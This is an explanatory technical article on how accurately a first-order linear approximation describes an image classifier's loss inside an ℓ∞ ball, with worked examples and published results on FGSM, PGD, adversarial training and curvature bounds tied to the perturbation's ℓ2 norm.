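# How well a linear approximation of a network's loss holds inside an ℓ∞ ball, and why the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation matters

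## What is the linear approximation of a loss, and over what region is it used?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Someone who knows the weights of a neural network classifier can usually find an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the network puts in the wrong class. The fastest methods for finding adversarial examples, and for training networks to withstand them, compute one derivative of the network's loss at the original image and then treat the loss as a linear function of the pixel values near that image. The accuracy of this approximation depends on how far the perturbed image is from the original, and in which direction.

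### The loss as a function of the image

Let x be the image, written as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The loss ℓ(x) measures how badly the classifier does on x, given the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

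Ordinary training changes a network's weights to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image x to raise the loss. The attacker therefore uses the input gradient g, the derivative of the loss with respect to x. It has d entries, and the i-th is the rate at which the loss rises as coordinate i rises. One backward pass through the network computes all of them.

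Write δ for the perturbation, the change added to the image. The first-order Taylor approximation of the loss is

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩,

where ⟨g, δ⟩ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The gap between the two sides, |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩|, is the linearisation error. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, take the largest value of this gap over all permitted perturbations, which they call γ, as their measure of how far the loss around x departs from linearity.

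As a constructed example, suppose a classifier takes a two-pixel image, computes the score z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ and gives the correct class the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The numbers here are calculated from the definitions, not taken from an experiment. At x = (0.5, 0.5), the score is 1, the loss is 0.313 and the input gradient is (−1.08, 0.54), so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1.

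| Perturbation δ | Euclidean length | Predicted change in loss | True change | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.100 | +0.108 | +0.124 | 0.017 |
| (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.141 | +0.161 | +0.200 | 0.038 |
| (+0.1, +0.1) | 0.141 | −0.054 | −0.050 | 0.004 |

From the first row to the second, the largest change to any pixel does not increase, but the perturbation is longer and the error more than doubles. The third perturbation is exactly as long as the second but gives a tenth of the error. The error therefore depends on both the length and the direction of the perturbation, even in this example. The score z is linear in the pixels, so all the error comes from the curvature of the logarithm and the exponential that turn the score into a loss.

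### The ℓ∞ ball and the lengths inside it

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute value of any of its coordinates. The ℓ∞ ball of budget ε contains every perturbation δ that changes no coordinate of the image by more than ε. It is a d-dimensional cube with side 2ε, centred on the image. Its 2ᵈ corners are the perturbations that change every coordinate by exactly ε, up or down.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) first argued for this region in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store 8 bits per channel, which loses differences below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to a change smaller than that in every coordinate. The budgets in common use are larger. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the standard value is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels. For the much larger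 photographs of ImageNet, Qin and colleagues use 4/255 as one of their two budgets. The precision argument no longer applies at these sizes, and the ball is instead a proxy for visual similarity, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) present it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

A cap on each coordinate leaves the perturbation's length largely undetermined. This length is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. Setting all but k coordinates of a corner to zero leaves the ℓ∞ norm at ε but gives an ℓ2 norm of ε√k. The length therefore ranges from ε when k = 1 to ε√d when k = d, and shrinking individual coordinates gives the values in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) use this construction in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* to vary the length at a fixed ℓ∞ norm. They print the range as starting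 from zero, but a perturbation with a coordinate of size ε has length at least ε.

A point drawn uniformly at random from the ball has an ℓ2 length between the extremes, typically ε√(d/3), because each coordinate is uniform on [−ε, ε] and has a mean square of ε²/3. This is smaller than the length at a corner by a factor of √3. The lengths below use these formulas with d = 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and d = 150,528 for ImageNet images at 224×224 pixels.

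| Perturbation | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate changed by ε | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Uniform random point | 1.00 | 3.51 |
| Half the coordinates changed by ε | 1.23 | 4.30 |
| Corner | 1.74 | 6.09 |

The CIFAR-10 corner is 55 times as long as the one-coordinate perturbation, and the ImageNet corner is 388 times as long, although the ℓ∞ norm is the same within each column. ImageNet's corners are three and a half times as long as CIFAR-10's, even though its budget per coordinate is half as large, because it has 49 times as many coordinates. The length of a random point hardly varies in so many dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the length is about 0.008, so a uniform draw practically always has a length within a few hundredths of 1.00 and is essentially never close to the centre of the ball.

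### Attacks built on the approximation

An attacker wants the δ in the ball that makes ℓ(x + δ) as large as possible. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard for neural networks, which in practice means that nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. Replace the loss by its linear approximation, though, and the problem becomes easy. The attacker now has to maximise the sum of gᵢδᵢ with each δᵢ between −ε and ε. The cap applies to each coordinate separately, so each term can be maximised by itself. The most that term i can contribute is ε|gᵢ|, and it does so when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The solution is

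δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted gain in loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε‖g‖₁, the budget times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Its perturbation is a corner of the ball, except at coordinates where the gradient is exactly zero, and so it has the greatest length the ball allows. (In practice the attacker also clips the result so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The lengths above ignore this.)

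FGSM maximises the linear approximation exactly, but how close it comes to maximising the loss itself depends on the linearisation error γ. Qin and colleagues prove that no perturbation in the ball changes the loss by more than |⟨g, δ⟩| + γ, so the true maximum is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ. By the definition of γ, the loss at the FGSM point is at least ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ, so FGSM misses the true maximum by no more than 2γ. FGSM is optimal if the gradient is constant throughout the ball, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion state, because γ is then zero.

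When the linear approximation is poor, FGSM may miss the worst point in the ball, but it can still find it. If every coordinate of the gradient keeps its sign throughout the ball, the loss rises steadily towards the FGSM corner, so that corner is the worst point. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, where the loss curves but depends on the pixels only through a linear score. The two-pixel classifier above is an example. The second row of its table is the FGSM perturbation, and no other permitted change raises the loss more, even though the linear approximation has an error of 0.038.

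Two kinds of random perturbation serve as comparisons for FGSM. A random corner moves each coordinate by +ε or −ε with equal probability. It has the same length as the FGSM perturbation, so any difference in their effects must come from direction. A point drawn uniformly from inside the ball differs from FGSM in direction and is also shorter. Goodfellow and colleagues used both as controls when they trained networks on the MNIST handwritten digits with ε = 0.25. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples reduced this to 17.9%, while training on random corners left it at 86.2% and training on uniform noise at 90.4%. Their explanation is that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, including the gradient, so on average it neither raises nor lowers the linearised loss.

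The stronger and slower alternative is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes several smaller sign steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ))).

The clipping moves any coordinate outside [−ε, ε] to the nearest end of the interval. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) point out in *Fast is better than free* that this is the same as projection for the ℓ∞ ball. PGD also relies on the linear approximation, but only over the length of one step. Wong and colleagues test their CIFAR-10 networks with a step size of α = 2/255 and a radius of ε = 8/255, so each PGD step covers an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.43, while FGSM covers 1.74 in its single step.

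PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum either, so the case for using it as the benchmark is empirical. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and found that the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They accept that isolated, much higher maxima could exist, and conclude only that gradient-based methods are unlikely to find them.

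At every step, adversarial training uses an attack to perturb the images against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the weights that minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss in the ball. Any attack can be used to approximate this inner maximum, and using the linear approximation gives FGSM training. FGSM training is faster than PGD training, because PGD with N steps needs N gradient computations for each batch before each weight update. With the same speed-up techniques on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues needed 12 minutes to train with FGSM and 69 minutes with seven-step PGD. PGD training has nonetheless become the de facto standard, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026).

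The main reason is a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. During single-step adversarial training, the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data.

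### The linearity hypothesis

In a 2015 ICLR paper, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly, and they derived FGSM from this theory. Early explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument starts with a single linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. The ℓ∞ norm of this shift is ε regardless of the number of inputs, but the change in output grows in proportion to n. With the CIFAR-10 values above, the output changes by about 96 times the size of an average weight. Many input changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large change in output, even in a purely linear unit. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that real networks are close enough to linear for the same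 thing to happen, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. One such component is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive inputs through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

The evidence they gave supports part of this. FGSM reliably fooled a wide variety of models, which shows that the sign of the gradient is a damaging direction for them. They describe radial basis function (RBF) networks as resistant. These are strongly nonlinear models whose response fades with distance from a learned centre. A shallow one still misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples on MNIST, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. FGSM's success on the other models does not show that ⟨g, δ⟩ is close to the true change in the loss, and the MNIST budget of 0.25 was about eight times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10. They also plotted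 a network's class scores for one digit as ε varied and found them conspicuously piecewise linear. But that network consisted of maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions, so its scores are piecewise linear along any straight line. The accuracy of the linear approximation depends on how many pieces there are between the image and the FGSM point, and how much the slope differs from one to the next.

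Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that splits the line between two images exactly into the segments on which the network is linear. In MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart crossed many such segments, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. A linear approximation could still be accurate if the segments had nearly equal slopes, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line. The average discrepancy was over 250%.

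Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. For the networks they tested, the claim that an image and its adversarial counterpart share one linear piece, or even roughly one slope, does look untenable. A weaker version survives, because an attack only needs a direction in which the loss keeps rising. Goodfellow and colleagues required only that the perturbation have a positive product with the gradient and that ε be large enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur's figure also compares gradients, not values of the loss, so it doesn't show how large the linearisation error is. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured that error a year later.

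## How large is the error in trained networks?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how the linearisation error changes with a perturbation's ℓ2 norm while the largest change to any pixel stays fixed. They expected the error to grow with the norm, based on a second-order Taylor expansion. That argument requires a twice-differentiable loss, which ReLU networks do not have, so they ran the experiment to check that the pattern still holds in these networks.

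### The coordinate-zeroing experiment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion start at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255 and set a fraction of the perturbation's coordinates to zero, which reduces its ℓ2 norm without changing its ℓ∞ norm. They average the linearisation error of the resulting perturbation over 512 CIFAR-10 test images, and repeat this for different fractions to get a curve of error against ℓ2 norm.

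A perturbation's length grows with the square root of the number of coordinates it changes, so making it much shorter requires zeroing most of them. Halving the length of a CIFAR-10 corner, from 1.74 to 0.87, requires zeroing three quarters of its 3,072 coordinates, which leaves 768. Reducing it to a quarter of its original length leaves only 192.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this for the FGSM corner and for random corners. They used two copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, one with standard training and one with PGD adversarial training. In both networks, the error depended strongly on the ℓ2 norm for both kinds of corner, and it was much higher for FGSM. The two kinds of corner have the same ℓ2 norm when they have the same number of zero coordinates, so the higher error for FGSM corners must come from their direction.

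The results appear only as plots. The vertical axis runs up to 5 for the standard network and to about 0.13 for the PGD-trained one. If the curves fill their panels, as they normally do, PGD training reduced the largest average error by a factor of roughly forty.

An error near 5 is very large for this loss, since a classifier that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of only 2.30. But much of such an error can come from the cross-entropy loss itself, even if the network is perfectly linear. Suppose a two-class classifier has a score of z = 10 for the correct class and the loss log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and FGSM lowers z linearly to −5. The loss rises from 0.00005 to 5.007. The linear approximation predicts a rise of only 0.0007, because the loss is almost flat at z = 10, so the linearisation error is 5.006. A standard network classifies most images very confidently, so the linear approximation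 of its loss tends to miss nearly all of the rise.

The experiment shows that the ℓ∞ norm alone does not determine the error, but it does not show that the ℓ2 norm is the right replacement. Removing coordinates from the perturbation lowers the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) as well as the ℓ2 norm. An error that depended only on the number of changed pixels would also give a rising curve. The last part of this section describes how shrinking all the coordinates equally would help separate these possibilities.

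### The worst error in the ball

The linear approximation may be less accurate elsewhere in the ball than at FGSM corners or random corners. Qin and colleagues' measure γ accounts for this because it is the largest error anywhere in the ball.

They adversarially trained several Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks, which have 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The networks differed only in the number of PGD steps used in training: 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Throughout training, they estimated γ on the training images by running a separate 50-step search for the perturbation that maximised the linearisation error instead of the loss. The search used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate.

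γ was on the order of 10 in networks trained with one or two PGD steps, and on the order of 0.1 in those trained with four or more. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, an error of 0.1 in the loss means that the linear approximation gets this probability wrong by a factor of about 1.1, while an error of 10 means a factor of about 22,000.

The search gives a lower bound on the true γ, because it may miss the worst point. A measured value of 10 means the approximation fails badly somewhere in the ball. If the measured value is 0.1, the true γ could still be much larger. However, the same search found errors a hundred times larger in the other networks, which is some evidence that the small values are accurate.

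The change between two and four steps may not occur in every training setup. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later trained a smaller network with two PGD steps at the same budget, using a different learning-rate schedule and a step size of ε/2, and obtained better robustness than Qin and colleagues had with their own two-step method. They did not report γ for this network, but the result suggests that two steps can be enough to keep the loss reasonably regular, and that the details of training matter as well as the number of steps.

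Both papers report errors of around 0.1 for networks trained with a strong attack. This is a little surprising, because on any one image γ is at least as large as the error at the FGSM corner and could be much larger. One possible explanation is that the FGSM corner is close to the worst case for the approximation in these networks. The comparison is rough, though, because the architectures differ and one paper used test images while the other used training images.

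### Errors at random points in a vision transformer

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured the local linearity of a Swin transformer on ImageNet. A vision transformer divides an image into patches that exchange information, and Swin restricts this exchange to local windows that shift from layer to layer. Most of Swin's activation functions are smooth, unlike the ReLU.

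Their measure does not use a gradient. For each image they draw two points x + η₁ and x + η₂ uniformly from the ball of budget 4/255, and a mixing weight a between 0 and 1. They then compute

| a·ℓ(x + η₁) + (1 − a)·ℓ(x + η₂) − ℓ(x + aη₁ + (1 − a)η₂) |²,

which is the squared gap between the mixture of the two losses and the loss at the mixed point. If the loss is linear throughout the ball, the gap is always zero.

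They averaged this over 10,000 validation images for three versions of the network. The first had natural training, which is ordinary training on unperturbed images. The second was also trained on unperturbed images, but with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. The third was trained adversarially with three PGD steps. The table gives their means and two quantities calculated from their figures. One is the square root of the mean, which is in units of loss. The other is the typical squared gap, which is ten to the power of the mean logarithm. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

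| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean squared gap | Square root of the mean | Typical squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0% | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | 0.060 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gradient penalty | 52% | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0043 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| PGD, three steps | 56% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0029 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The mean error for natural training is 433 times the mean for PGD training. Because the measure squares the gap, this corresponds to a factor of about 21 in the loss. The means also depend heavily on a few images. In the naturally trained network, the mean is about 130 times the typical value, and the standard deviation, 2.69 × 10⁻², is more than seven times the mean.

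These numbers measure something different from the much larger ones from CIFAR-10. A uniform random point has a smaller ℓ2 norm than a corner and does not follow the gradient, so it avoids both conditions that made the error large in the coordinate-zeroing experiment. The gap between two random points also differs from the Taylor error at one of them. If the loss is exactly quadratic in the ball, it follows from the definitions that the average signed gap, before squaring, is one third of the average Taylor error at a uniform random point.

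The linear approximation's error can be small at random points and very large along an attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line from each of 1,000 images to the result of a five-step PGD attack. The naturally trained network's average loss quickly rose above 6.9, the loss of a classifier that assigns equal probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At random points inside the same ball, the linear approximation of this network's loss is typically off by about 0.005.

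The losses of the two robust versions of the network are about equally curved at the unperturbed image. The average spectral norm of the input Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input), which measures the strongest curvature in any direction, was 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with PGD training, against about a million with natural training. Divided by the length of the gradient, the curvature was very slightly higher for the PGD-trained network, at 2.17 against 2.15. Yet over the whole ball, the PGD-trained network's mean squared gap is less than half that of the gradient-penalised network. Along the attack line, the curvature of the gradient-penalised network rises well above that of the PGD-trained one soon after leaving the image. A penalty that acts only at the training images can evidently reduce the curvature there without reducing it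 as much nearby.

### The error as a fraction of the output

The errors so far are absolute, in units of loss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) uses a relative error as one of several candidate measures of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are of little use for finding them. This error is the difference between the predicted class's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) at the perturbed image and the linear prediction of that logit, divided by the size of the perturbed logit.

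Gomes's measure has the advantage of isolating the network's linearisation error, because it leaves out the conversion to a loss. In the constructed example above, where the score fell along a straight line from 10 to −5, the relative error of the score is zero, although the loss has a linearisation error of 5.

Gomes applied it to 25 ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28 networks for CIFAR-10. The table shows six of them. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published defences that train on specially constructed perturbations.

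| Network | Test images, 8/255 | Test images, 16/255 | Training images, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 3.85 | 30.2 | 1.76 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| FGSM training at 8/255, still robust | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.072 |
| FGSM training at 8/255, after catastrophic overfitting | 3.37 | 148.5 | 1.10 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 2.97 | 9.36 | 0.014 |
| Feature Scatter | 2.01 | 8.01 | 0.019 |

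Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter have the lowest relative errors of all 25 networks on the training images, but the highest of the eleven published defences on the test images. The test errors are the better indication of their robustness, since the two defences keep 76% and 71.5% test accuracy under FGSM but only 39% under AutoAttack. Measuring linearity only on training data, as Qin and colleagues did for γ, would have made these two look like the most linear networks in the study.

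The relative error has its own weakness. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss's linearisation error unchanged, but it changes the number that Gomes divides by. A falling logit can also pass through zero, which makes the ratio arbitrarily large. This may explain the value of 148.5, which is 44 times the same network's value at half the budget. Gomes's definition also does not specify the direction of the perturbation, so the results cannot be compared directly with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's curves for FGSM and random perturbations.

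Across the 25 networks, the relative error at 8/255 tended to be larger when accuracy under FGSM was further above accuracy under stronger attacks. Gomes wanted a measure of masking to behave this way, but still preferred two measures that compare directions instead of the size of the error: the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the cosine between successive PGD perturbations.

### Why the measures can disagree

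The choice of measure hardly affects the comparison when the networks are very different. Multi-step adversarial training lowers the error by a factor of about 40 in the coordinate-zeroing experiment, about 20 in the transformer after taking the square root, and 9 on Gomes's test images. The choice becomes important when the networks are more similar, or when training has made the loss regular in some places but not in others.

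Two invented losses show how the order can reverse. Each is a linear part ⟨g, δ⟩ plus a quadratic term. Loss A adds s², where s is the distance δ covers in the direction of the FGSM corner, so it curves only in that direction. Loss B adds 0.1 times the squared ℓ2 norm of δ, so it curves equally in every direction. Suppose the linear part predicts a gain of 6 at the FGSM corner for loss A and 0.15 for loss B. With the dimension of CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, the errors are as follows.

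| | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst error in the ball | 3.02 | 0.30 |
| Average error at uniform random points | 0.0003 | 0.10 |
| Worst error divided by the gain FGSM predicts | 0.50 | 2.0 |

Loss B is ten times closer to linear than loss A when measured by the worst error. But loss A is about 300 times closer when measured by the average error at random points, because a random point in 3,072 dimensions moves very little along any one direction chosen beforehand. Loss A also has the smaller relative error, for the unrelated reason that its gradient is forty times larger.

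The right measure of error depends on its purpose. A small γ guarantees that FGSM comes close to the maximum of the loss. A small average error at random points does not guarantee this, but the average takes little compute and detects networks whose loss is irregular everywhere. The relative error is the more natural choice for judging whether the gradient is a useful guide, because an error of 0.3 is harmless when the predicted gain is 6 but makes the prediction useless when the predicted gain is 0.15.

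The same average error can come from very different distributions across images. An average of 0.1 over a hundred images could mean an error of 0.1 on every image, or an error of 10 on one image and none on the rest. The wide spread in the ImageNet results suggests that large naturally trained networks are closer to the second case. A median or a plot of the whole distribution would distinguish the two.

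### Repeating the experiment

The coordinate-zeroing experiment is cheap to repeat. It needs one backward pass per image and one forward pass for every perturbation. A version that also includes the missing control would go like this:

1. Take several hundred test images and a trained network in evaluation mode. For each image, compute ℓ(x) and the input gradient g.
2. Build the FGSM corner ε · sign(g) and several random corners.
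3. Put the coordinates in a random order. For a range of values of k, keep the first k coordinates of each corner and zero the others, using the same order for the FGSM and random corners.
4. For each of these perturbations, build a companion by multiplying the whole corner by √(k/d). The companion has the same ℓ2 norm, but all its coordinates are still in use.
5. Record ℓ(x), ⟨g, δ⟩, ℓ(x + δ) and the actual ℓ2 norm of δ separately for every image, and only then compute errors and averages.

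The order in which coordinates are dropped affects the result, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not specify the order they used. A random order is the neutral choice. Dropping the coordinates with the smallest gradients first keeps more of the predicted gain, so it tests a different set of perturbations at the same length. The table compares the options at half the length of a CIFAR-10 corner. All its values follow from the definitions.

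| FGSM perturbation | Coordinates changed | Largest change | ℓ2 norm | Predicted gain, as a share of the full corner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corner | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 100% |
| Random three quarters zeroed | 768 | 8/255 | 0.87 | 25% on average |
| Three quarters with smallest gradients zeroed | 768 | 8/255 | 0.87 | at least 25% |
| All coordinates halved | 3,072 | 4/255 | 0.87 | 50% |

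If the ℓ2 norm determines the error, zeroing coordinates and shrinking them should give the same curve. They do for the invented loss B, where halving the norm either way reduces the error to a quarter of its value at the corner. For loss A, halving every coordinate also reduces the error to a quarter, but zeroing three quarters of the coordinates reduces it to a sixteenth, because the perturbation then covers only a quarter of the distance along the one direction that affects the error. A zeroing curve well below the shrinking curve would therefore be a sign that many pixels produce the error by acting together, and that the norm only partly explains it.

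A perturbation at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball usually pushes some pixels below 0 or above 1, and an attack would clip them back into that range. If the experimenter clips the image but predicts the loss from the unclipped δ, the prediction can be wrong even when the loss is exactly linear. For example, if FGSM brightens a pixel that is already white, the predicted loss rises, but clipping undoes the change and the pixel has no effect on the true loss. The experimenter can either leave the image unclipped, since the network can still process those values, or clip it and recompute δ and its length from the clipped image.

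Numerical precision matters more here than in most measurements of accuracy because the linearisation error is a small difference between larger numbers. Half precision, often used to speed up training, represents a loss between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.001. The typical gap in the PGD-trained transformer is 0.0004, which is smaller than one step and would be lost to rounding. Andriushchenko and Flammarion train in half precision but evaluate robustness in single precision, because inaccurate gradients can make a network appear more robust than it is. Double precision is safer still for the shortest perturbations.

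Half precision can also round a very small gradient to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM doesn't change those coordinates, and if the entire gradient is zero it returns the original image with a linearisation error of zero. Such images lower the average error, even though their tiny gradients are the least informative about how the loss behaves further away. This is most likely to happen on images that the network classifies very confidently. Gomes reports an average gradient norm of 0.068 on test images for an ordinary ResNet-18, and 0.0007 on training images. It is worth counting the zero coordinates and reporting the result with and without the affected images.

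It is best to report both the absolute error and a relative one. Dividing the error by the predicted change ⟨g, δ⟩ works for FGSM perturbations but not for random ones, whose predicted change is often close to zero by chance. The predicted gain for the full FGSM step, ε‖g‖₁, can serve as the divisor for both. This ratio also becomes unstable when the network is very confident, and it exceeds 7,000 in the constructed example with the straight score. In such cases, the median is more informative than the mean.

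The sign of the error is also worth reporting, because the absolute value hides it. In a confident standard network, the linear approximation usually predicts too small a rise in the loss. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction in networks with masked gradients and found that it rises sharply close to the image and then drops, so the linear approximation predicts far too large a rise.

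## Why does the error depend on the perturbation's length when the change per pixel is capped?

In the linear approximation, changing one pixel doesn't affect what another contributes to the loss. The largest part of the error is usually a sum over pairs of pixels. The cap keeps each term in that sum at most proportional to ε², but a perturbation that changes more pixels adds more terms. The simplest bound on the whole sum uses the perturbation's ℓ2 norm.

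### The second-order term

The function φ(t) = ℓ(x + tδ) gives the loss along the straight line from the original image (t = 0) to the perturbed image (t = 1). Its slope at the start, φ′(0) = ⟨g, δ⟩, is the change in loss that the linear approximation predicts. Its second derivative is φ″(t) = δᵀHδ, where H is the input Hessian at x + tδ. This is the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of coordinates (i, j), including those with i = j.

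Suppose first that φ″ has the same value q all along the line. The slope then grows steadily from ⟨g, δ⟩ to ⟨g, δ⟩ + q, so on average it exceeds its starting value by q/2, and the loss ends q/2 above the prediction. If φ″ varies, Taylor's theorem gives the same result with the Hessian taken at some point along the way:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩ = ½ δᵀH(x + tδ)δ, for some t between 0 and 1.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this identity for the linearisation error of a classifier's loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion omit the factor ½ from the second-order term, which doubles the predicted error. The omission does not affect their argument, which concerns only how the error changes with length.

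In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) derive the Hessian of the loss for a classifier that applies the logistic function to a linear score with weights w. It is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where p is the predicted probability. For the two-pixel classifier from the start, w = (4, −2) and p = 0.731, so the second-order term is 0.098(4δ₁ − 2δ₂)². For the three perturbations in the earlier table, this gives estimated errors of 0.016, 0.035 and 0.004, while the true errors are 0.017, 0.038 and 0.004.

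### From the second-order term to a bound

The Hessian is symmetric, so it has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalue λₖ is the curvature of the loss along the k-th. Let cₖ be the component of δ along that eigenvector. Then

δᵀHδ = λ₁c₁² + … + λ_d c_d², and ‖δ‖₂² = c₁² + … + c_d².

The first sum is the second with each term weighted by an eigenvalue. If no eigenvalue is larger than L in absolute value anywhere on the line, then |δᵀHδ| is at most L‖δ‖₂², and

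linearisation error ≤ (L/2)‖δ‖₂².

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) derives the same bound on the second-order term. The absolute value is necessary because a network's loss can curve downwards as well as upwards, and a large negative eigenvalue adds as much error to the approximation as a positive one of the same size.

The bound uses the ℓ2 norm partly for convenience. Among all perturbations of a given ℓ2 length, the one with the largest δᵀHδ points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software finds easily. Ma and colleagues note that maximising the second-order approximation over the ℓ∞ ball is NP-hard, although maximising the first-order one takes a single line of algebra. They therefore work with the ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, the smallest that contains the ℓ∞ ball.

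L has to cover the whole line, not just the original image. Ma and colleagues warn that the loss often follows an S-shaped curve on the way to an adversarial example, with very little curvature at the start, so the Hessian at x gives a poor estimate of the loss further out. The confident classifier from the last section, whose score falls in a straight line from 10 to −5, is an extreme case. At a score of 10, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score is 0.000045, which predicts an error of 0.005, about a thousandth of the true error of 5.006. The second derivative peaks at 0.25, where the score crosses zero. With that value, the bound is 28, between five and six times the true error.

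A related bound depends on the length of the change in the logits rather than in the pixels. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) proves that the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits has norm at most ½ for any network. The loss, as a function of the logits, therefore differs from its linear approximation by at most a quarter of the squared length of the change in the logits. This bounds only part of the linearisation error, because the logits may themselves be nonlinear in the pixels.

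You and Lee also trained networks on this bound in place of the usual loss. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the substitution raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.1 percentage points at a budget of 4/255 but by only 0.7 points at 16/255. They attribute the smaller gain to the bound becoming looser as δ grows. That is plausible, but accuracy is indirect evidence for it, because the task also gets harder at larger budgets.

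### The number of pixels

A perturbation that reaches a corner of the ℓ∞ ball has ℓ2 length ε√d, so the error bound there is Lε²d/2. This bound grows in proportion to the number of pixels, d, even though the cap on each pixel, ε, stays the same. The figures below are calculated from this formula.

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate changed by ε | 0.0005 L | 0.0001 L |
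| Uniform random point (typical) | 0.50 L | 6.2 L |
| Corner | 1.51 L | 18.5 L |

The predicted gain from FGSM also grows with dimension, but more slowly. If all the gradient's coordinates have the same size, the predicted gain is ε√d‖g‖₂, and dividing the error bound by this gain gives Lε√d/(2‖g‖₂). So if L and ‖g‖₂ stay fixed, the bound on the relative error grows as √d.

But L usually changes when d does. Suppose someone enlarges a 32×32 image to 224×224 by turning every pixel into a 7×7 block, and the network begins by averaging each block back to one value. The enlarged image has 49 times as many coordinates, but L is 49 times smaller, because each new pixel has only a forty-ninth of the original pixel's influence and the loss curves less as a result. The two factors cancel, so the bound at a corner stays the same. They would not fully cancel for a network that uses the fine detail in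 a large photograph.

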